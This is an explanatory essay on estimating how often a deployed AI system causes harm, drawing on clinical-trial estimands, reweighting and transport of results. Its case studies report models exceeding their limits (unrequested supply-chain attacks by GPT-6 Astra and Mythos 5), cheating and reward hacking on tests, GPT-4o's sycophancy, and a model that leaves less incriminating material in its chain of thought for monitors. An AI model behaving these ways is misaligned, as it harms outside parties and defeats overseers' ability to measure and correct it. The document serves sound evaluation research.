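# Using tests, replays and past incidents as evidence about the safety of a deployed AI system

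## Why a test result is not a rate of harm in use

Before a company releases an AI system, and each time it changes one, it gathers evidence about the harm the system might do by running tests, rerunning old sessions with the new version, and rebuilding past accidents to see whether they would happen again. Regulators, customers and the company's own reviewers want to know how often the system will do harm in use, and how much of that harm a particular precaution will stop. The evidence does not measure either of these directly. Estimating them requires statistical inference, much like using a drug trial to estimate how the drug will affect the patients who later take it.

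The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises. In results from September 2026, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target depends on. AISI designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, and the tests ran with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking activity) switched off. The 29.2% figure is not the share of ordinary GPT-6 Astra sessions that end in an attack, because the test did not measure how often real sessions start from such a situation, and the filters are on in live use.

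In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), each run began with a hard security challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, on a system where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool response, so no attack could reach a real system. The team had a model write 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations were likely to elicit an attack, and ran each scenario five times. They counted a run as a completed attack once the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, even if the project's simulated maintainer blocked it, so "completed" is a little strong. But some runs hit their budget while the model was still stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA, and longer runs might have raised the figure.

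Other versions of this test have given very different percentages for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes results from an earlier round of AISI's testing.

| Version of the test | Runs with the behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier round, standard instructions (OpenAI) | 60 of 499 | 12% |
| Earlier round, internet access more explicitly ruled out (OpenAI) | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |
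| AISI's published evaluation (Souly and colleagues) | not given as a count | 29% |
| Ten scenarios with the most attacks in early testing (Souly and colleagues) | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| Same ten, plus a line putting everything unlisted out of scope (Souly and colleagues) | 4 of 49 | 8% |

This is not a clean experiment, because the rows may not all count the same act and AISI made its simulation more realistic after the early testing. Even so, results ranging from 0.4% to 52% make it hard to give GPT-6 Astra a single attack rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's laboratory, gives the general reason, which is that a measured harm rate depends jointly on the model, the method of eliciting the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even though the model stays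 the same.

Even a perfect score on a test is not a rate of harm in use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. But no security staff responded to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

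### Incidence and efficacy

People who cite test scores as safety evidence usually want to make a claim about either incidence or efficacy. Incidence is how often a defined harmful event occurs per unit of use in live operation. The unit can be a turn of conversation, a session, a user or a month, and the rate is hard to interpret unless the unit is stated. Efficacy is the share of harmful events that a safeguard or a change of model prevents, compared with a stated alternative. It equals one minus the ratio of the rate with the change to the rate without it. If a service has 100 harmful events a month and a safeguard would cut them to 20, its efficacy is 80%.

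A difference between two models on the same test sometimes holds in live use even when the absolute rates do not, but the two Astra documents show why this can't be assumed. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with 29% of runs against 6%. OpenAI tested much the same temptation by setting very hard hacking problems with a poorly protected server nearby that was outside the assignment and held a way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Someone who read only one of these results could conclude either that the new model makes out-of-scope attacks several times more common or that it eliminates them, depending on which one they read. Which result is closer to live use depends on the situations users produce, and neither test measures that.

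### What each kind of evidence holds fixed

A static test is a fixed set of prompts or tasks that testers give to a system outside live use. AISI's 100 scenarios count as one, even though the simulated environment responds to the model, because the list of scenarios does not change with what users do. Testers can give every model the same tasks and include situations that are too dangerous or too rare to wait for in live use. But the test does not measure how often each situation comes up in use. Developers also often deliberately fill a test with cases that earlier models got wrong, which widens the gap between the failure rate on the test and the rate in use. OpenAI built its main set of safety conversations that way and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

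This kind of selection can also distort comparisons between models. One of OpenAI's tests consists of prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat past GPT models. The older models score badly on it, as OpenAI says it expected. Some of the newer model's lead on such a test would appear even if it were no more robust than the older ones, because the prompts were written to defeat only the older ones. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training GPT-6 Astra, the newer model. This checks whether Astra merely learned to resist familiar attacks, but those prompts were still selected to defeat the older models.

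In a replay, the tester takes logged sessions, inserts a changed model or safeguard at some point, and works out what it would have done. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. An automated monitor then flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It raised 34 flags for GPT-6 Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

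OpenAI's replay takes its mix of situations from real work, which is a large improvement on a written test. But because the replay holds the past fixed, it omits what users would have said next and the new tasks they will give a more capable model. It also covered only tasks whose files and conversation OpenAI could recover, all of them from its own staff. OpenAI therefore treats the result as an extra signal about internal risk, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

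An incident reconstruction rebuilds one past harmful event so that investigators can try a different system or safeguard. The July 2026 incident at AISI happened during an exercise that tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. In one run, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted that run just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was using, then let it continue with simulated tools. When they added 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real outsider, the model continued the attack in every sample they observed. When they also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

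That is close to an efficacy figure, but only for one situation. A reconstruction keeps the circumstances of a known failure but leaves out the information that would show how common those circumstances are. It also starts from an event that somebody noticed. According to Help Net Security, AISI calls past incidents a valuable tool for assessing models but says a full assessment also means finding failures that no earlier model has shown.

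### An invented example

In this invented example, a company runs a coding agent that handles one million sessions a month. A harmful event occurs when the agent, without permission, deletes or overwrites files outside the folder the user named. The company plans to replace the agent's model and, at the same time, add a safeguard that reviews each action before it runs. Its evidence is 500 written test tasks, 200,000 logged sessions and 12 past incidents.

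The managers want to announce how many sessions per million will involve the harmful event after the change, and what share of such events the safeguard will prevent. The 500 tasks reflect what their writers thought worth testing. The logs show what users asked for, but the old model gave the answers. The company knows of 12 incidents but does not know how many others went unreported. Dividing 12 by the number of sessions would give the rate of reported incidents, which could be well below the rate of harm.

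### Rates, intervals and graders

A rate is a count of events divided by a count of opportunities. A rate measured from a sample depends partly on chance, and a confidence interval expresses how much. If a study were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval calculated each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. For the 60 attacks in 499 runs in OpenAI's system card, the standard calculation gives an interval of 9.5% to 15.2%.

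That calculation assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that once the underlying rate is known, the outcome of one run gives no further information about the outcome of another. This is doubtful here, because the number of runs fits a design of 100 scenarios with five runs each, and a scenario that produces the behaviour once will probably produce it again. If all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the study would contain only 100 independent results, and the interval would widen to roughly 7% to 20%. The correct interval is probably between the two in width, since Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, reports that the same agent often gets different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Both intervals are for the rate in AISI's scenarios, so running more scenarios of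 the same kind would narrow them without improving the estimate of the rate in live use.

Efficacy estimates are uncertain too. OpenAI's 53% reduction comes from comparing 34 flags with 73, and treating those counts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 69%. If the invented company's new model passes all 500 test tasks, its failure rate could still be up to 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. In a service with a million sessions a month, that would be 6,000 sessions, even if the tasks perfectly represented live use.

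The mix of cases in a test set will not match the mix in live use, so investigators need to divide the cases into strata, which are groups defined before testing, such as sessions with a given level of access. Suppose 4% of the company's sessions give the agent access to the whole disk, and the harmful event occurs in 1 in 2,000 of those. In the other 96%, where access is narrower, it occurs in 1 in 100,000. The service then has about 30 events a month. Now suppose the test designers sensibly wrote half their tasks for whole-disk access. Even if the tests measured the rate in each stratum exactly, the plain average over the test set would predict 255 events a month, more than eight times too many. The company can correct this by weighting each stratum's rate by its share of live sessions, but only if it knows those shares.

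All of these counts also depend on a grader, the person or model that decides whether an output qualifies as the harmful event. A grader can flag a harmless case (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). When the event is rare, false positives can far outnumber correct flags, even if the grader seldom makes mistakes. Suppose the company's grader catches nine in ten of the 30 real events and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions. It will produce about 27 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones.

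The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's replay. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000 would generate 27 false flags for each model. Without those, GPT-6 Astra would have 7 real cases and GPT-5.6 Sol would have 46, a reduction of 85% instead of 53%. Missed cases could mean that the true reduction is smaller. OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and it found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating material there. Some of the drop in flags may therefore be a drop in detection, and the flag counts alone are not enough to determine how much.

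Even with a perfect grader, someone has to decide what to count. Researchers at Princeton University point out that ordinary accuracy scores count a badly formatted answer and a deleted production database as equal failures, so a good average can hide the cases that matter most. The invented company should therefore write down the exact quantity it wants to estimate, its estimand, before anyone runs a test. Next it should check what must hold for a result to carry over to live use, including that the model does not act differently when it recognises a test. Then it can sample its tasks and logs, replay sessions and rebuild incidents with the new model and safeguard, and use the results to forecast how the live service will perform. After releasing the new version, the company can check that forecast against what happens.

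## Stating the quantity before the test is run

Medicine has a standard form for stating an estimand. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, finalised it in November 2019 as guideline E9(R1). The American version, from the Food and Drug Administration, is FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). An estimand in this form has five attributes:

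- the population of patients that the question concerns
- the treatment, and the alternative to compare it with
- the outcome to record for each patient
- the handling of intercurrent events, which are events after treatment begins that affect what the outcome means or whether it exists, such as a switch to another drug, or death
- the summary measure, such as a difference in average outcomes

ICH wants trial teams to fix the estimand first, then choose an estimator (the method of calculation), which produces an estimate (the number). The choice of data should not determine the estimand. AI developers can easily get this backwards because they often already have the data. The invented company has 500 test tasks, which most directly measure the failure rate on those tasks, but its managers asked for a different quantity.

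The form leaves some questions open even in medicine. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) lists topics that still needed clarification six years after ICH finalised the form. But its five attributes carry over to AI systems fairly directly.

### Population, treatment and outcome

For an AI system, the population is a set of live uses over a stated period. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5-series "Thinking" models from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from staff, Enterprise customers, the API and the coding agent Codex. Its rates describe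 only the traffic that remained, and a claim about all of ChatGPT would need a different population.

The period also matters, because in their data the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than it changed when the next model arrived. Changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) complicate that comparison.

The treatment is the whole configuration that users will use, including the model, the system prompt, the tools, the limits on time and spending, and the safeguards. The model's name alone is not enough to identify the treatment, since one extra line of instructions sharply lowered GPT-6 Astra's attack rate in AISI's tests.

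A safeguard's overhead is also part of the treatment being tested. Zhang (2026) distinguishes the effect of turning on a component as it will ship from its effect when total spending is held equal, in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of how researchers evaluate add-on tools and skills for AI agents. A safeguard that reviews every action slows the agent down, so some of the fall in harm may come from the agent getting less done. A company deciding whether to ship the safeguard can legitimately count that as part of the effect, but it should also report the lost work.

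The outcome is an event plus a rule for recognising it. In practice, the rule is a grader with fixed instructions. A badly worded rule will distort the rate, but leaving out the event is worse.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its offline tests had generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different live users, and the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

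OpenAI's A/B test avoided the usual weaknesses of a pre-release test because it gave real users the actual update. But it recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a flattered user may well give a thumbs-up. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The update also added thumbs data to the model's training rewards, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A larger A/B test would still not have measured sycophancy, because it would only have measured user approval more precisely.

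### Refusals, time-outs and interventions

The intercurrent events in an agent's session include refusals, time-outs, exhausted budgets and users who stop the agent midway. A service may also switch models partway through. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked.

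The rule for handling such events can greatly change a result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed, and METR got three very different results from the same runs, depending on how it counted those attempts.

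| Rule for cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting the rule-breaking attempts as failures measures how long a task the model can complete by permitted means, while counting them as successes measures how long a task it can pass by any means. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

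ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events. METR's standard method is a composite strategy, which counts the event as part of the outcome. A treatment-policy strategy uses the outcome whether or not the event happened, so a session that the user interrupted still counts, as does any harm it caused. A while-on-treatment strategy counts only what happened before the event, such as harm before the service switched models.

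Under a hypothetical strategy, the quantity is what would have happened without the event. If the invented company planned to let its agent run unattended, it would need this strategy to estimate how many files the agent would have deleted had no user stepped in. Nobody observed those outcomes, so the estimate would rest on strong assumptions. A principal-stratum strategy narrows the population to cases in which the event would occur (or would not occur) under a given treatment. This usually needs strong assumptions too, because nobody can see which cases those are.

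Lost logs are missing data, not intercurrent events. If the company failed to save a session's record, the outcome still exists and belongs in the count, so the gap should be handled in the estimator. A budget limit, by contrast, belongs in the estimand. For example, AISI's 29% for GPT-6 Astra is the rate of attacks within the budget that AISI allowed.

### The invented company's two estimands

Let $s$ stand for a session that a customer starts in the target period, with its opening request, files and permissions. Let $Y_s(a)$ equal 1 if the harmful event would occur with configuration $a$ running the session, and 0 if it would not. Statisticians call $Y_s(a)$ a potential outcome, because it has a meaning even for a configuration that the session never gets. An agent can act differently each time it runs, so write $\mu_a(s)$ for the probability that $Y_s(a) = 1$. Over $N$ sessions, the incidence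 under configuration $a$ is

$$I(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \mu_a(s)$$

and the efficacy of $a$ compared with an alternative $b$ is

$$\text{Eff}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{I(a)}{I(b)}.$$

Both incidences in the ratio cover the same sessions. Customers may give a more capable agent riskier work, so comparing last month's rate with next month's would mix that change with the effect of the release.

The invented company could fill in its two estimands like this:

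| Attribute | Incidence after release | Efficacy of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All sessions that customers start in the first full month after release | The same sessions |
| Treatment | New model with its release prompt and tools, safeguard on | The same configuration, compared with the safeguard off |
| Outcome | The agent deletes or overwrites at least one file outside the named folder without permission, and a reviewer confirms it under a written rule | The same |
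| Intercurrent events | Sessions with refusals, time-outs or user interruptions stay in, and any harm in them counts; a deletion that the user approved when asked does not count | The same rules with the safeguard on and off |
| Summary | Sessions with the event, per million sessions | One minus the ratio of the two incidences |

Under the rule on approvals, a safeguard that asked permission for every action would score very well if users got into the habit of clicking yes, because each bad deletion would count as approved. The company should therefore report how often users approve deletions outside the folder, with the safeguard on and off. The FDA suggests an additional estimand of this kind for treatment-policy strategies.

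The company has to choose the alternative $b$ carefully because it is changing both the model and the safeguard. Suppose the event occurs in 30 sessions per million with the old model and no safeguard, and would occur in 10 per million with the new model and the safeguard. The release as a whole then has an efficacy of 67%. The safeguard's efficacy is 80% if the new model without it would have a rate of 50 per million, but 33% if that rate would be 15. The managers asked about the safeguard, so the company has to estimate the rate for the new model without the safeguard, a configuration it does not intend to ship.

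A poorly chosen summary can also mislead. Managers might ask what share of tasks the new model makes worse. Running both models a few times on each task and counting the tasks on which the new one did worse can greatly overstate that share. In Zhang's example, two configurations each succeed half the time on every task, and testers run each three times per task. The new configuration will look worse on about 34% of tasks even though it is worse on none, and adding more tasks does not remove the error.

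### Turns, sessions and users

The choice of unit alone can change a failure rate by a factor of 20. Suppose a chatbot fails in 30 of every 100,000 turns, and every session has 20 turns. Then 100,000 sessions contain 2 million turns and 600 failures. If failures are independent, nearly every one falls in a different session, so about 600 sessions contain a failure (the exact rate is $1-(1-0.0003)^{20}$, or 598 per 100,000). If failures cluster completely, so that a session that fails once fails at every turn, the 600 failures fall in only 30 sessions. In general, the share of sessions with a failure equals the failure rate per turn times the average number of turns per session, divided by the average number of failures per failing session.

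A safeguard's efficacy also depends on the unit. In the completely clustered case, a safeguard that ends a session after its first failure removes 19 of every 20 failing turns, so its efficacy per turn is about 95%. But it has zero efficacy per session, because the same 30 sessions still contain a failure.

Published figures can also differ depending on the unit counted. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), gives the company's estimate that signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania appear in about 0.07% of weekly active users and 0.01% of messages. Anyone who quoted one of these figures without its unit could be off by a factor of seven. Both are rates of distress among users, not of failures by the model.

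When sessions vary in length, an analyst can calculate even a rate per turn in two ways, by pooling all the turns, which gives long sessions more weight, or by working out a rate for each session and averaging those. Trials that assign whole clusters of patients, such as all the patients of one hospital, to a treatment involve the same choice. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, distinguish the average over participants from the average over clusters, and warn that a method suited to one may be biased for the other when outcomes depend on cluster size. The formula for the cluster average in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* gives every cluster equal weight, however many people are in it.

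Suppose 90 sessions of 5 turns contain no failures, while 10 sessions of 100 turns fail in 2% of their turns. The pooled failure rate across all turns is 1.4%, while the average of the session rates is 0.2%. Failure rates may well depend on length in this way, since OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Williams and colleagues sample uniformly from user turns and grade only the reply to each one, so their rates are pooled.

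The hypothetical company counts sessions rather than deleted files because its managers want to know how many jobs go wrong. The number of deleted files wouldn't show this, since one bad session might delete a single file or 400.

### Events that happen during the run

Judging the safeguard by the sessions in which it stepped in does not give its causal effect. Zhang explains why with a similar case, in which an agent can choose to look up a skill (a set of reusable instructions for some kind of task).

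Comparing tasks where the agent looked up a skill with tasks where it did not doesn't show whether the skill library helps, because the agent may look things up mainly when a task is hard. Rerunning every task with the library off, then comparing the two runs only for tasks where the agent had used it, can also mislead, as Zhang's counterexample shows. Suppose all tasks are identical, a fair coin toss decides whether each run succeeds, with or without the library, and the agent uses the library in exactly those runs that succeed. The runs with a look-up then have a success rate of 100%, while their reruns with the library off have a rate of 50%, so a useless library appears to add 50 percentage points. If the same coin toss decided both runs of a pair, the apparent gain would be zero.

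Let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the outcomes with the library on and off, let $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ be their expected values on task $x$, and let $R_1 = 1$ mean that a look-up happened in the run with the library on. Zhang splits the paired difference into three parts:

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid R_1 = 1] = \underbrace{E[\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x) \mid R_1 = 1]}_{\text{effect of having the library}} + \underbrace{E[Y_1 - \mu_1(x) \mid R_1 = 1]}_{\text{luck, library on}} - \underbrace{E[Y_0 - \mu_0(x) \mid R_1 = 1]}_{\text{luck, library off}}$$

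Running the same task twice removes the differences between tasks but not the luck within a task, because the look-up is part of how the run went. The real effect in the sum is that of having the library available, which is different from the effect of looking something up.

The choice of comparison can reverse the answer. Zhang discusses a study by Cho and Park of 17 language models on coding and mathematics tasks. On tasks where they retrieved a skill, some models did better than on tasks where they did not, but worse than they did on the same tasks with skills switched off. Cho and Park describe the second comparison as dependent on their protocol, not as an unbiased causal effect.

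Suppose the invented company's safeguard raises an alert whenever the agent is about to delete files outside the folder, but a fault keeps it from ever blocking anything. Nearly every session with an alert ends in harm. If the company reruns those sessions with the safeguard off, the agent will often take a different path and do no harm, so the faulty safeguard will appear to cause the deletions. A safeguard that worked most of the time could look harmful for the same reason. The FDA warns of a similar problem in drug trials, where the patients who stop taking the test drug often differ from those who stop taking the control.

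The company can avoid the problem by comparing all sessions with the safeguard on to all sessions with it off, or by making the same comparison within groups it defined before the run, such as sessions with the same level of access. To measure the effect of blocking after an alert, it has to intervene when the alert occurs, for instance by deciding at random whether the block takes effect.

### Benchmark accuracy, generalized accuracy and live use

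A failure rate on a test set can refer to two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test.

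Suppose testers run an agent five times on each of 100 scenarios. It never fails in 80 of them and fails 60% of the time in the other 20, so its overall failure rate is 12%. If testers ran the same 100 scenarios again, the result would vary only because individual runs vary, and the 95% interval is about 12% plus or minus 2 points. If they wrote 100 new scenarios of the same sort, they might get 15 troublesome ones or 25, which widens the interval to plus or minus 5 points. Running each scenario 50 times instead of five would narrow the first interval to plus or minus 0.6 points, but the second only to plus or minus 4.7. To narrow the second much further, testers need more scenarios.

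Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 language models on three common benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could then say that one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but could not conclude that it is better at questions of that kind. Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions.

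Neither quantity is a rate in live use. Whoever wrote the test determines what counts as "similar to those in the test". If the invented company's tasks include too many cases of whole-disk access, even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy will reflect that imbalance. Reweighting can correct the imbalance but cannot add situations the test writers never thought of. More broadly, NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its introduction to a separate draft guide from January 2026, that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

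### Leaving room for discovery

One objection is that a team that lists its outcomes in advance will find only what is on the list. The sycophancy case partly supports this objection. The warning OpenAI got came from informal checks, in which some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well.

Fixing an estimand limits only the numerical claims a team can make. The team can still look for anything it likes. FDA does not require a documented estimand for each exploratory objective, but it asks trial teams to report whether they specified each analysis in advance, introduced it while still blind to the results, or added it afterwards. If the estimand has to change partway through, the team should normally amend the protocol openly.

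Williams and colleagues have a new model write replies to past conversations, and an automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on their list. They add anything important to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each category, and only then measure how often each one occurs. In a retrospective check, the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", a new way of gaming the training reward that appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. OpenAI later registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, including one that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur above a stated rate.

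Ideally, an auditor who finds a problem measures its rate in different sessions. Suppose a system has 100 different odd behaviours, each with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions, and an auditor reads 10,000 sessions. By chance, the most frequent behaviour will probably appear four or more times, and the auditor will notice that one. Its rate in those sessions will then be at least four times the true rate. The invented company could let its auditors read half of its logged sessions freely, write down the events to count and the rules for grading them, and then estimate the rates from the other half.

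Some findings will come too late for the quantity to be stated in advance, or will be too vague to grade. The GPT-4o testers' unease could not have been used to estimate how often a problem occurs, but OpenAI could have delayed the release because of it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

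## What must hold for a result to carry over

The invented company has results from 500 test tasks and needs to estimate from them the incidence it wants to know. This is a problem of transport, which means using a result from one population or setting to estimate the same quantity in another.

Demographers have adjusted rates to fit new populations for about a century, but Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, found that the conditions that make this valid had received little formal treatment. Most writers listed threats, or reasons a result might not carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect this is because naming a threat looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. AI developers often do the same. OpenAI, for example, correctly warns that error rates on its safety conversations do not represent average traffic, but nobody can estimate the error rate in live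 traffic from that warning. An estimate requires someone to state and defend an assumption under which the result does carry over.

In Pearl and Bareinboim's main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures how well a treatment works in each age group, and investigators want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the investigators can multiply each age group's Los Angeles result by that group's share of New York's population and add up the products.

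### The reweighting formula

The same method works for test tasks. Divide the live sessions into strata $h$, such as levels of access, with $N_h$ sessions in each. The incidence $I(a)$ is an average over all $N$ sessions, so it splits into averages over the strata:

$$I(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\mu_a(s) = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\left(\frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{s \in h}\mu_a(s)\right) = \sum_h p_h\, r_h^{\text{live}}(a)$$

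Here $p_h$ is the stratum's share of live sessions and $r_h^{\text{live}}(a)$ is the failure rate within it. So far this is only arithmetic. The company doesn't know the live rates, because it has not released the new version yet. If it assumes that each one equals the rate in the tests, it can substitute:

$$I(a) = \sum_h p_h\, r_h^{\text{test}}(a)$$

Suppose the company runs its 500 tasks on the new model with the safeguard on, and sorts the tasks and its logged sessions by the access the user grants at the start. In a read-only session, the user asks questions about code and tells the agent not to change anything, though the agent is still technically able to write. In an editing session, the agent may change files in the named folder. In a session with shell access, it can run any command on the machine.

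| Kind of session | Test tasks | Failures | Failure rate | Live share | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 50 | 0 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Editing | 150 | 1 | 0.67% | 28% | 0.19% |
| Shell access | 300 | 18 | 6% | 2% | 0.12% |
| All | 500 | 19 | 3.8% | 100% | 0.31% |

The raw failure rate is 3.8%, but the reweighted rate is 0.31%. The raw rate is twelve times higher mainly because 60% of the tasks involve shell access and only 2% of live sessions do.

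Reweighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few tasks. In a month with a million sessions, each read-only task stands for 14,000 sessions, while each shell task stands for about 67. Survey statisticians call these numbers design weights. None of the 50 read-only tasks failed, but the true failure rate for read-only sessions could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. Since 70% of sessions are read-only, a rate that high would add 4.1 percentage points and bring the total to 4.4%, which is higher than the raw rate. The company has tested most where failures are most likely, which is sensible for finding bugs, but it has learned little about the sessions that make up most of its traffic.

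### The conditions in words and symbols

*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions under which a medical trial's result carries over to a different population. It applies its methods to a heart surgery trial in which 780 of 2,099 eligible patients agreed to be randomly assigned a treatment. Among the participants, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by an estimated 3.0 percentage points. For the patients who declined to take part, the estimate after adjustment was about 1.4 points. Both estimates are uncertain enough that surgery may have had no benefit.

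Some of the tutorial's conditions concern how a trial assigns treatments. AI testers can meet those easily, because they choose which configuration runs each task and can run several configurations on the same task. The table below lists the remaining conditions as they apply to AI tests. It adds a condition on measurement, because the tutorial assumes that trials measure everything without error. In the table, $q_h$ is stratum $h$'s share of the test tasks, and $g(x,y)$ is the grader's verdict on a session that began in state $x$ and in which the agent did $y$.

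| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour within strata | In each stratum, the system fails as often in tests as in live use | $r_h^{\text{test}}(a) = r_h^{\text{live}}(a)$ |
| Overlap | Every kind of session in live use also appears in the tests | $q_h > 0$ whenever $p_h > 0$ |
| Same version | Users get the configuration that the testers ran | $a_{\text{test}} = a_{\text{live}}$ |
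| Same measurement | Graders in both settings give the same record the same verdict | $g_{\text{test}}(x,y) = g_{\text{live}}(x,y)$ |

Developers can easily break the same-version condition without noticing. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest forecasting errors to mismatches between their test set-up and the live service, not to changes in what users asked for. If the hypothetical company edits its system prompt after running the 500 tasks, the results apply to a configuration that no customer will use.

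The same-measurement condition can fail because testers can often see more than anyone can in live use. In a test, the company can compare the disk before and after each task and find every deletion. After release, it may have only the agent's logs and customer complaints. If its reviewers find half the real events, they will report a rate of about 0.15% even if the true rate is still 0.31%. The company could check for this by giving the reviewers only the logs from the test tasks and counting how many of the 19 failures they miss.

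### When the tests leave something out

Overlap fails completely when live use includes something that no test covers. Suppose 3% of live sessions connect the agent to cloud storage and none of the 500 tasks do. Reweighting can't help, because there is no result to weight. In medicine, Dahabreh and colleagues recommend restricting the target population to people who could have joined the trial, so a trial of patients under 85 supports claims only about that age group. The company could similarly limit its claim to the other 97% of sessions, but that changes the estimand, and the managers should know that it has changed.

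Overlap can also fail by chance when the strata are narrow. Three levels of access, 20 programming languages and five project sizes make 300 strata, and a test with 500 tasks will leave many of them empty. Broad strata avoid this but make the same-behaviour condition harder to believe, because sessions within each stratum vary more.

Analysts can soften this trade-off with an outcome model, a statistical model that predicts the outcome from a session's features, so that results in well-tested strata inform the estimates for sparse ones. Dahabreh and colleagues compared this approach with weighting in simulations. In a simulated trial of about 200 people from a cohort of 2,000, with strong selection into the trial, weighting estimates had 15 to 58 times the variance of outcome-model estimates, depending on how the weights were scaled. "Doubly robust" estimators, which combine the two approaches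 and remain valid if either the outcome model or the model behind the weights is correct, had two to three times the variance of the outcome model. But every model in these simulations had the correct form, and a company can't count on that. A wrong outcome model can give a precise estimate that depends very little on the data, especially where overlap is poor.

### Tasks written to provoke failure

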